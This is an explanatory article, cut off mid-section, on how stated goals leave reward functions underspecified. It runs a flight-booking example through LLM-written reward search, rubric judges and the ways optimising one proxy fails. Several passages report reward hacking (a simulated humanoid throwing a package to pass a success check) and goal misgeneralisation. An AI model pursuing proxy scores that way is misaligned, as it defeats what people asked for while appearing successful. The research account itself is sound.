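# From Goals Stated in Words to Sets of Candidate Reward Functions

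## Reward functions and what a stated goal leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns to act in ways that maximise a numerical score. A reward function gives a number to each state, action or course of events, and the score is the total of these numbers. People usually state their goals in sentences, so somebody has to turn the sentence into a reward function before the agent has anything to maximise.

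Many reward functions fit the same stated goal. An agent would behave identically under some of them. Others lead to the same behaviour in familiar situations but different behaviour in new ones. A stated goal is underspecified when several reward functions fit it and the best behaviour differs between them. A designer can choose one function and hope it matches the intended reward, the function that captures what the person wants (many papers call it the true reward). Alternatively, the system can keep a candidate set, the collection of reward functions that remain possible readings of the goal, and consider all of them when it acts.

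### Decision processes, policies and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

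A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Booking a flight is about the smallest decision process there is. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, treat it as a process with a single step: the agent looks at a few flights and books one, so a trajectory is just one choice of flight. They also use the simplest common form of reward, a linear one:

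r = w·φ

Here φ is a list of features (measurable properties of the outcome, such as price or carrier) and w is a list of their weights. The reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. Lin and colleagues used eight features and let each weight take one of five values from −1 to 1, which gives 5⁸, or 390,625, possible weight lists.

### Three flights and three readings

Suppose a traveller tells a booking agent, "Book me the cheapest flight to the meeting." Three flights are available, and R1, R2 and R3 are reward functions the traveller might have had in mind.

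| Flight | Price | Travel time | Arrival | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | 11 hours | late | **−90** | −200 | −290 |
| B | $140 | 3 hours | on time | −140 | **−170** | −140 |
| C | $115 | 6 hours | on time | −115 | −175 | **−115** |

R1 is minus the price. R2 subtracts the price and $10 for every hour of travel, so A scores −90 − 110 = −200. R3 subtracts the price and a further $200 for arriving late. All three are linear in price, hours and lateness (1 if late, 0 if not), with weights (−1, 0, 0) for R1, (−1, −10, 0) for R2 and (−1, 0, −200) for R3.

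An agent that maximises R1 books flight A, one that maximises R2 books B, and one that maximises R3 books C. All three are reasonable readings of the goal. R1 follows the wording most closely, R2 fits someone whose time is worth money, and R3 means "the cheapest flight that gets me there before the meeting starts". B beats C by only 5 under R2, while C beats A by 175 under R3. Listing these readings doesn't settle how probable each one is or which flight to book while all three are still possible.

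### Changes to a reward that change nothing

Two reward functions can differ and still express the same goal. Multiplying the R2 column by three leaves B on top, and so does adding 200 to every entry, which changes the column to 0, 30, 25. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied which such changes preserve the optimal policy in decision processes generally. Positive scaling is the most familiar one that does.

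Adding a constant to every reward is safe only if all trajectories have the same length. The constant is added once per step, so a longer trajectory collects it more often. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes both ways this goes wrong when episodes can end at different times. Subtracting a large enough constant makes it best to finish as fast as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it best to prolong the episode. For example, if the journeys were scored leg by leg, with three legs for A, two for C and one for B, a bonus of 100 per leg would turn the R2 totals into 100 for A, 25 for C and −70 for B, and the slowest flight would rank first. This cannot happen with one booking per trajectory, or in a discounted process that never ends, where a constant c adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every return.

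Ng and colleagues identified one further harmless change. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory the additions cancel, leaving a term that depends only on the starting state (if the process terminates, the final state must have zero potential). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still carry positive additions, but that no policy can raise its total by going around the loop. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition may make a worse policy look best.

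A candidate set does not need separate entries for R2, three times R2, and R2 plus 200 if the reward is used only to find the best policy. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless in an application if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result there. R1, R2 and R3 do not all give the same result on a table of three flights.

### How evidence bears on the candidates

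To tell the candidates apart, a system needs some assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The most common one is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice: people choose better options more often, in proportion to the exponential of their reward. For a person with reward R, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

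where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Take a traveller whose reward is R2. With β = 0.1 the formula gives B about 60%, C about 37% and A about 3%. With β = 1, B gets more than 99%.

Adding a constant to R doesn't change these probabilities, because it cancels from the numerator and denominator. But multiplying R2 by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, which is the step from 60% to 99% just described. Although this rescaling doesn't change which flight is best, it greatly changes what can be inferred from a choice, because under this assumption the size of the gap between two options determines how often people choose the worse one.

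Economists call the formula the multinomial logit model, and for choices between two options it is the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that the formula covers far more than explicit choices. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, switching a robot off is a choice over leaving it running, and a spoken instruction is a choice among the things the person could have said. Somebody has to specify the set of options and which robot behaviour each one corresponds to, and they can get the set wrong when the options are implicit. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form. If all one knows about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward, this distribution makes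 the fewest further assumptions.

Real people are not simply good choosers with noise added, and the formula has critics. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference. This makes sense because a system that assumes people are nearly infallible will treat a careless choice as firm evidence of what they want. The paper also reports that the formula could approximate many known systematic biases tolerably well if the system learned β from the person's behaviour.

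Bayes' rule then turns such choice probabilities into probabilities of the candidates. For a finite list of candidates R₁, R₂, and so on, and a piece of evidence e,

P(Rᵢ | e) = P(e | Rᵢ)·P(Rᵢ) / Σ P(e | Rⱼ)·P(Rⱼ)

P(Rᵢ) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before the evidence. P(e | Rᵢ) is the probability that a person with that reward would have produced the evidence. The denominator sums over the whole list so that the resulting probabilities, called the posterior, add up to one. If two candidates start at one half each, and the person does something that has probability 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second, the posterior is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

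With a short list, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Over large spaces of reward functions, the exact calculation is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues note, so researchers approximate it. The rule also only moves probability around within the list, a limitation that more computing cannot remove. If the intended reward is missing from the list, evidence in its favour will raise the probability of whichever listed candidate resembles it.

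### Where the openness comes from

Some of what the goal leaves open comes from its wording. "Cheapest" could refer to the ticket alone, the ticket plus a checked bag, or the whole trip, including a taxi at midnight. "To the meeting" could name a destination or require being there when the meeting starts. R1 fits the first reading and R3 fits the second.

Speakers also leave out considerations that matter to them. The traveller's request does not mention hours, but R2 counts them. These omissions are normal. Lin and colleagues observe that people who talk to such systems mostly want to get a specific task done rather than describe their preferences in full. In their experiment, one player received a hidden reward function over flights and had to tell another player, in ordinary English, which flight to book. One request was "one stop that is short", which helps to pick out a flight from the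 options on the screen but conveys only a fraction of the eight weights behind it.

A more detailed description of a goal can still leave open how much each consideration matters. Some players in the same experiment tried to describe as much of their reward function as they could, but Lin and colleagues found that the trade-offs between features remained ambiguous. In the flight table, suppose the traveller had asked for something "cheap, but not too long", and set lateness aside. This request mentions both price and hours but leaves out how much money an hour is worth to the traveller. A is best if an hour is worth less than $5, C if it is worth between $5 and about $8.33, and B if it is worth more.

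A stated goal also leaves open what to do in situations the speaker did not foresee. Suppose B and C sell out, and the only remaining flight that arrives on time costs $300. Under R3 that flight scores −300 and A scores −290, so the agent books A, which arrives after the meeting starts, to save the equivalent of $10. A variant of R3 with a lateness penalty of $500 would book the $300 flight. Both functions select C from the original table, so that choice could not have distinguished them. This kind of openness seems different from the others. A traveller could say at once whether a late arrival is acceptable, or roughly what an hour is worth, but may have no settled preference about a case they never considered.

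These kinds of gap overlap. Lateness could be classed as vagueness in the phrase "to the meeting" or as an unmentioned consideration, and the classification makes little difference. Each gap adds its own alternatives to the candidate set, so a list of the possible meanings of "cheapest" would still miss most of the variation.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

A list of candidate reward functions can contain the intended goal only if a reward function can express that goal. Reinforcement learning researchers largely assume that one can. This assumption is known as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests a version of the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the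 action and the next state. It considers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each, it proves that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

One of their examples is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Always going left satisfies it, as does always going up, but no Markov reward makes the four constant policies better than all the others. To see why, suppose a traveller booking a return trip is happy with airline X or airline Y as long as both legs use the same one, and the state records only which leg comes next. The total rewards for X-then-X and Y-then-Y have the same sum as those for X-then-Y and Y-then-X, because both sums contain the same four leg rewards. If both matching trips are optimal, both mixed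 trips must be optimal too.

Adding the outbound airline to the state fixes this case. But in general, rewards that depend on history become hard to learn as the history grows, which is one reason Abel and colleagues give for focusing on Markov rewards. Their simulations suggest that the problem also arises outside contrived examples. In nearly every setting they tried with small random environments, Markov rewards could not express all of the randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies. They also describe efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report failure otherwise, but these algorithms need the task as an explicit set or ordering, which a sentence does not supply.

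For some tasks, a reward function can express the task in each of several environments, but no single reward function can express it in all of them. This result is relevant to unforeseen situations.

None of this applies to the one-step flight booking, where three numbers can represent any ranking of the three flights. For tasks with many steps, a candidate set made up of Markov rewards may not contain the intended goal, however large the set is.

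## Turning a sentence into a single reward

Most systems that take goals in words turn the sentence into one reward function and train an agent on it, rather than keeping R1, R2 and R3 as candidates. A model can learn to do this from examples of commands and of people carrying them out. A language model can write the reward as a program, or serve as the reward itself by grading behaviour against written criteria. Each approach has to settle what the sentence left open, often in a different part of the system from the one that processes the sentence.

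### Learning from commands and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The language-conditioned version trains on commands paired with demonstrations and learns one reward function that takes the command as an input. MacGlashan and colleagues did this in 2015 with a reward built from hand-designed symbols. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues replaced the symbols with a neural network that works on images.

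One reason to learn a reward, rather than map words directly to actions, is that a reward can transfer more easily to new settings. Fu and colleagues give the example of a household robot told to "go to the fruit bowl". The reward can be little more than a fruit bowl detector, which works in any house, whereas a policy needs a different route in every house. A system that maps words directly to actions therefore has to generalise about language and navigation at the same time.

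Their training procedure assumes noisily rational demonstrators who choose among whole trajectories, with β = 1. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample a task, with its demonstrations and its command L.
2. Compute the best policy for the current reward r_θ, and how often that policy takes each action in each state, ρ\*(s, a).
3. Compute how often the demonstrators take each action in each state, ρᵈ(s, a).
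4. Change the network's parameters θ in the direction Σ (ρᵈ(s, a) − ρ\*(s, a)) · ∇r_θ(o(s), a, L), where o(s) is what the robot sees in state s.

The update raises the reward for whatever the demonstrators do more often than the computed policy does, and lowers it for whatever they do less often. It stops when the frequencies match. Step 2 requires a full map of the house, but only during training. The finished reward depends only on the robot's view, its action and the command, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can use it in an unmapped house.

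The experiments used 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. Each task had a command, either "go to X" or "move X to Y", and ten demonstrations. Of these, 236 tasks combined familiar objects and places in new ways, and 173 were in houses that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues report that the learned rewards generalised to both groups, while policies trained directly on the commands generalised poorly.

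All the commands came from a fixed grammar, and the demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, so each command had one correct meaning. The experiment therefore doesn't test underspecified goals, but we can work out from the update rule what would happen with them. Suppose half of the travellers who say "cheapest" hold R1 and book flight A, the other half hold R3 and book C, and nothing in the input tells the two groups apart. The update stops only when A and C are equally likely, so the fitted reward gives A and C the same score and puts B far below them. This reward describes a traveller who is indifferent between A and C, but none of the travellers are, because those with R1 prefer A by 25 and those with R3 prefer C by 175.

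Newer systems can skip the demonstrations by using a model already trained on images and captions. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) score each camera frame by how closely it matches a goal sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", with a penalty for resembling the starting scene. The score rose from one stage of a task to the next 72% of the time in frames from successful runs of five simulated robot tasks. In their training experiments, they add the score to a hand-written reward. Their full formula also includes a bonus that grows as the task nears completion. This bonus is not one of the harmless additions that Ng and colleagues identified, so it could change which policy is best.

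### Writing the reward as code

When a language model writes the reward, it takes a description of the task and of the environment, often the environment's source code, and writes a program that computes a number from the environment's state. For the flight booking, the program could be one line, such as `return -price` for R1 or `return -price - 200*late` for R3.

Robot tasks need longer programs. A reward given only for success is too sparse to learn from, because an untrained robot almost never succeeds. Engineers therefore write dense rewards, which also give credit for partial progress, such as moving the hand towards the door handle. Much of a typical generated program consists of these aids to learning and has little to do with what the person wants.

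*Language to Rewards*, from 2023, used a reward function as the link between a language model and a motion controller. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes two systems that took the idea further. Text2Reward wrote dense reward programs and revised them with human feedback, and it matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of its 17 tasks. Eureka automated the revision as well. It beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and later systems mostly keep some version of its loop:

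```
input: task description g, environment description E,
       metric F, batch size N, number of rounds T

best_reward = none;  best_score = -infinity;  feedback = none

repeat T times:
    ask the language model for N reward programs,        # generate
        given g, E, best_reward and feedback
    for each program R that runs without errors:
        policy[R] = train an agent on R                  # train
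        score[R]  = F(policy[R])                         # evaluate
    W = the program with the highest score in this batch
    if score[W] > best_score:
        best_reward = W;  best_score = score[W]
    feedback = summary of scores and training curves     # revise

return best_reward
```

In Eureka, the feedback is a text summary of how each reward term changed during training. Eureka usually tries 16 programs in each of five rounds, which takes 80 training runs.

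The loop contains two separate measures of behaviour. The agent trains on R, while F, a metric such as the success rate, judges the agent afterwards. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, write the problem as

R\* = argmax F(A(R)) over all reward functions R

where A(R) is the policy that a fixed learning algorithm reaches when it trains on R. The best reward by this definition is the one that trains the best policy according to F. Whether it resembles the intended reward doesn't enter into the formula.

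Each evaluation can take hours, and a full search hundreds of hours, so much of the recent work aims to waste fewer candidate reward functions. In logs from a tree search over seven two-handed manipulation tasks, Li and colleagues found that 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the current best nor appeared in any later prompt. Their system, ARBO, gives a language-model agent the complete record of past candidates, including training curves and error messages, and lets it choose what to consult. ARBO's mean success rate on ten two-handed tasks was 29.9% higher, in relative terms, than the average of five other search methods with the same budget.

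*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves parts of programs instead. It keeps a pool of reward modules, each covering one aspect of the task, and builds every candidate reward as a weighted sum of modules. If a whole round goes badly, it returns to the previous pool. On ten manipulation tasks, its average success rate was 0.708, against 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent, a tree search. Results varied a lot between tasks, however, and MLREF had the best result on only two of the ten. On seven other tasks, mostly locomotion, it had the best result on four and an average normalised score of 3.288, against 2.625 for RF-Agent.

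### LEARN-Opt and the average result

Eureka's loop still needs somebody to write F, a requirement that Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from written descriptions of the robot and the task. A language model writes eight reward programs, and any that fail unit tests go back for repair. After the training runs, a language model plans how to measure success, writes the measure as code, and writes a second function that ranks the candidates by it. The system does this three times to obtain three "analysers". Each analyser votes for one candidate, and the majority decides. The winner and its measurements go into the prompt for the next round, and the process runs for five rounds.

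Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks. They then retrained agents on the final reward from every run, using four new random seeds. The table shows the results, along with those for the simulator's hand-written rewards.

| Task and measure | Hand-written | Eureka, best run | Eureka, mean | LEARN-Opt, best run | LEARN-Opt, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
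| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beats the hand-written reward on four of the five tasks, although on the quadcopter and cabinet tasks the gap is smaller than the spread between seeds. For both systems, the mean across runs is worse than the hand-written reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls say that the average-case candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. The result is a bit stronger than that summary suggests, because the averages include only the final winner of each run, not the candidates that the search rejected.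 Someone who runs either system once should expect a worse reward than the hand-written one.

Running the system ten times produces ten winners. The best run in the table was chosen using the hand-defined measures in the left column, although LEARN-Opt is meant to work without such measures. It was also chosen on the same four seeds used for the reported results, so the "best run" columns probably overstate how well both systems perform.

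A further experiment replaced the measures that LEARN-Opt writes for itself in its loop with the hand-defined ones. The mean speed of the ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the mean quadcopter error fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and cabinet tasks improved only slightly, and pole balancing got worse. Poor self-written measures therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of the failures. The wording of the task may explain others. In the cabinet task, the stated objective is to open the cabinet door, but the hand-defined measure tracks the position of a drawer. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's near-total failure on this task to a gap between the stated objective and the source code Eureka receives.

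### One winner, chosen by a metric

A search that writes 80 reward functions for one sentence keeps only the one that scores best on F, whereas a candidate set keeps both R1 and R3 as possible accounts of what the traveller wants until evidence about the traveller rules one out. The search's score also depends on both what a reward function means and how easily an agent learns from it, so two functions with the same best policy can get very different scores because an agent learns faster from one of them.

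Suppose the population consists of R1, R2 and R3, and each agent learns to book the flight its reward function ranks highest. If F measures money saved, R1 wins because its agent books A. If F measures punctuality, R1 loses, and R2 and R3 tie. If F measures the price paid but disqualifies late arrivals, R3 wins because its agent books C. Whoever wrote F had therefore already chosen between the readings, and the 80 training runs add no information about the traveller.

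The same applies to the weights inside a reward. Liu and colleagues set each module's weight by combining a language model's assessment of the module's relevance with the correlation, during training, between its reward and performance on F. A travel-time module could get a low weight because F doesn't account for hours, however much the traveller's time is worth.

Some of these systems have features that sound closer to a candidate set. *R²E* (2026), which also searches 16 programs a round for five rounds, samples its language model at a setting that favours variety, to stop the search from settling too early on conventional code. The agent in ARBO writes down a "belief" between rounds about which program will score well under F. Li and colleagues compare this belief to the posterior in Bayesian optimisation, but note that it gives no calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

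*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the part of the reward that defines the task from the part that guides learning. A language model splits the task into subtasks and writes a function Φ(s) that estimates progress. The reward for each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a bonus when the robot succeeds. The progress term is a difference of potentials, so by the theorem of Ng and colleagues it can't change which policy is best, but it can make learning much faster. The system came close to 100% success on two tasks where the comparison methods stayed below 15%. The success test alone defines the task, and the language model does not write that test.

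That test is also a proxy, and it can be a poor one. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The benchmark's metric only checks whether the package reaches the target. With the reward that Eureka selected, the humanoid threw the package, which counts as a success. This is a case of reward hacking, where a policy scores highly on the proxy in ways that do not earn the intended reward.

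Lee and colleagues changed how the search selects a reward. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, splits the instruction into subtasks and uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1. The search then selects the reward with the highest average score. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's, with a similar success rate. On 12 tabletop tasks, both systems did well on both measures. A second vision-language model did the final grading, so the comparison depends on the two models not making the same mistakes. Still, unlike a bare success test, this selection rule at least uses the wording of the instruction.

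Keeping only the top-scoring reward also favours rewards that scored well by luck. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of their system, the reduced versions often picked rewards that did well in the search but worse in the final test. On the three tasks they checked, only the full system picked rewards that were best in both.

### What "uncertainty" means in Chain of Uncertain Rewards

Given its name, one system might be expected to represent doubt about the goal. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, has a language model write a reward with several terms, such as speed, stability and smoothness for a walking robot. The system then samples several versions of the code for each term Rᵢ and computes an uncertainty score:

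U(Rᵢ) = 1 − max(S_text, S_semantic)

S_text measures how similar the pieces of code are as strings, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. S_semantic compares them using CodeBERT, a model that represents code as vectors, so programs that do the same thing should count as similar even if they are written differently. If a term has a high score, the language model writes alternatives and the system keeps the most consistent one. The system then tunes the numbers inside each term separately using Bayesian optimisation, which finds good settings in few trials, and adds the terms back together.

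The score therefore measures disagreement between samples of code. The traveller's intent affects it only indirectly, if an ambiguous sentence leads the language model to write different code. For example, the lateness terms `-200*late` and `-500*late` lead to different bookings once B and C sell out, but they differ in only one character out of nine. If string similarity is the share of matching characters, S_text is about 0.89 and U is at most 0.11. If the language model leaves out lateness altogether, ten samples of `-price` would be identical and get U = 0, although the sentence still fits R1, R2 and R3.

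Mo uses a high score to decide which code to rewrite, and the process ends with a single reward. A high score could instead be a reason to ask the traveller a question or to keep both versions. Mo's approach makes sense for the paper's aim of making the search more efficient. With the uncertainty step, the system reached the same performance in about 20% fewer training iterations. On 20 two-handed tasks, the full system had a success rate of 65.6%, against 55.3% for Eureka and 56.9% for Text2Reward. These results support using the score to find code worth rewriting, but they don't test whether it tracks what a user left unsaid.

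### Judge models, constitutions and rubrics

Some goals are hard to write as code. A robot simulator records where the package is, but no variable records whether a medical answer is careful and complete. Developers who train language models on such tasks often use a second language model, the judge, to grade each response. The judge takes a prompt, a response and written criteria, and outputs a number that serves as the reward.

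The criteria can be general or specific. A constitution is a list of principles that applies to every prompt. In the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of responses under these principles, and a reward model trained on the comparisons supplies the score. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, positive for things the response should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge returns gₖ = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

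R = [ Σ wₖ·gₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|·(1 − gₖ) over negative weights ] / Σ |wₖ|

which always lies between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the flight booking might give weight 3 to "is the cheapest option", 5 to "arrives before the meeting" and −2 to "takes more than eight hours". Flight A is the cheapest but arrives late and takes 11 hours, so it scores 3/10 = 0.3. B and C arrive on time and take no more than eight hours, so both score (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. They tie because the yes-or-no verdicts don't record the $25 difference in price. The traveller supplied none of these weights, and raising the weight on cheapness to 8 would make A win, with 8/15 against 7/15 for the others.

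Training then typically uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO normalises each response's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For the scores 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, this gives about −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so training makes response A less likely and reinforces B and C equally.

Separate criteria seem to work better than one overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric rewards with judges that rate the whole response on a single scale. The best rubric variant did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Rubrics especially helped smaller judges and made the results depend less on judge size. They can also be useful where answers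 are checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which rubrics penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which a correctness check alone would reward.

No single judge or reward model suits every task, and training with the wrong one can make a model much worse. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained two small language models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and conversation. Training with one widely used reward model reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.5% to 11.3%. In their system, an agent picks a scoring tool for each query. If nothing in its library fits, it downloads a specialised reward model or writes a checking program.

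This raised Llama's average score across all the tests from 37.8 to 41.7, compared with 39.9 when GPT-5 judged every response. GPT-5 also ran the agent and graded the conversation tests, so the comparison is less independent than it looks. Reward functions that people had chosen for each domain left the average at 33.6, below the untrained model's score, so a sensible reward evidently doesn't guarantee good training on a mixture of tasks.

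Judges also make mistakes, and one response is to use several. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this during training and includes the spread between their scores in the training signal, whereas earlier work mostly used panels of judges only for evaluation. The spread is informative when a criterion is hard to apply, such as whether an explanation is clear. But all the judges grade against the same rubric, so their disagreement can't reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks. If the flight rubric contained only "is the cheapest option", competent judges would agree on flight A every time, whether or not the traveller minds arriving late.

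## What goes wrong when one inferred reward is optimised

A system that settles on R1 books flight A. If the traveller's true reward is R3, A scores −290 and C scores −115, so booking A has a regret of 175. Regret is how much worse an action scores than the best available one under a given reward function. Mistakes like this can start when the system infers the reward, when it searches for the highest score, or when somebody tries to correct it.

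### Considerations that get weight zero

If the system builds a linear reward from only the features that the request mentions, hours get weight zero, and so does lateness unless the system reads it into "to the meeting". The result is R1. A weight of zero implies that no delay could outweigh a saving of one dollar, so it isn't a neutral default. Under R1, an $89 flight that lands three days after the meeting scores higher than flight A.

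More choice makes this worse. Inconvenient flights tend to be cheaper, so the more fares an agent searches for the lowest price, the more inconvenient the flight it picks is likely to be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Taking resources from these attributes does not lower the proxy reward, so the agent continues until there is nothing left to take. Skalse, Howe and colleagues note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that the result applies only where each further unit of an attribute adds less value and requires giving up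 more of the others.

Including every attribute doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to proxies that cover everything the person cares about, and finds conditions under which optimising them is still catastrophic. In the flight table, a reward that subtracts the price and only $10 for lateness still selects A, which scores −100, over C, which scores −115.

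Asking people for a reward function instead of a sentence might avoid these problems. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well non-experts can write one. They showed participants videos of simulated robots and vehicles and asked for a specification that would produce the same behaviour. Each participant gave a goal (a list of facts that should hold at the end) and a reward (a table of scores for taking an action while a fact holds).

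Rani and colleagues call a specification correct if the target behaviour is optimal under it. A correct specification is underspecified if other behaviours are optimal too. It is overspecified if only the target behaviour is optimal but a smaller specification would do the same. For a traveller who wants flight C, a reward with only the lateness penalty is underspecified, because B and C tie. R3 with a further $1 subtracted per hour is overspecified, because R3 already selects C. R1 is incorrect because it selects a flight other than C. It is not underspecified in this sense, because it selects only one flight, although the sentence it was inferred from leaves doubt about which flight to book.

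In the main study, 15 people each specified three tasks. They got 21 of 45 rewards right, but only 8 of 45 goals. The most common mistake with goals was to include a fact that is true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", when the robot has to put the suitcase down before the end. In a follow-up with five participants, the videos also showed when each fact stopped being true, and participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. Rani and colleagues had expected people to underspecify more often than they overspecified, but in the main study 16 rewards were overspecified and only four were underspecified. Writing rewards took almost twice as long as writing goals, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

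The samples were small, and each task had only six or seven facts, which participants could pick from a list on the screen. The study therefore can't show how often people omit a consideration that nobody has listed for them. But even in these simple tasks, 24 of the 45 rewards in the main study were wrong, so asking people for numbers does not seem to avoid the problem.

### Features that come apart after training

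Suppose a system learns from the traveller's past bookings, and on all of those trips the cheapest flight was also the fastest. A reward based only on price and a reward based only on travel time each explain every booking, so which one the system learns depends on details of the learning algorithm. In the table of three flights, A is the cheapest and B is the fastest. If the traveller had been choosing for speed all along, a system that learned to go by price now books A, the slowest flight.

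A related failure can occur even when the reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe agents that received correct feedback throughout training and still learned to pursue an unintended goal. They define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when a system in a new setting can still achieve the intended goal but competently pursues a different one. Pursuing that different goal had led to good performance in training. A system that breaks down in the new setting does not count.

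Shah and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid, where it earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 when it collided with a monster. Shields earned nothing, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster it collided with. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. When they ran it for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early on and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

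Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. They found the same pattern without any reinforcement learning in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. After ten worked examples with two unknowns each, Gopher responded to a request to evaluate 6 + 2 with "What's 6?"

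A candidate set helps with the flight example because the system can keep both the price reward and the hours reward until a trip distinguishes between them. It would not obviously have helped the shield collector, whose reward function was right, because the problem arose in the step from reward to policy.

### Selecting the highest score selects errors

Even a reward function whose errors are purely random will overrate the options it ranks highest. Suppose there are 1,000 options, each with a true value V and a scoring error X, and the system can use only the score U = V + X. The values and errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

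1. The variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.
3. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is value: E[V | U] = U/2.
4. The top-scoring option is therefore worth about 2.3 on average.

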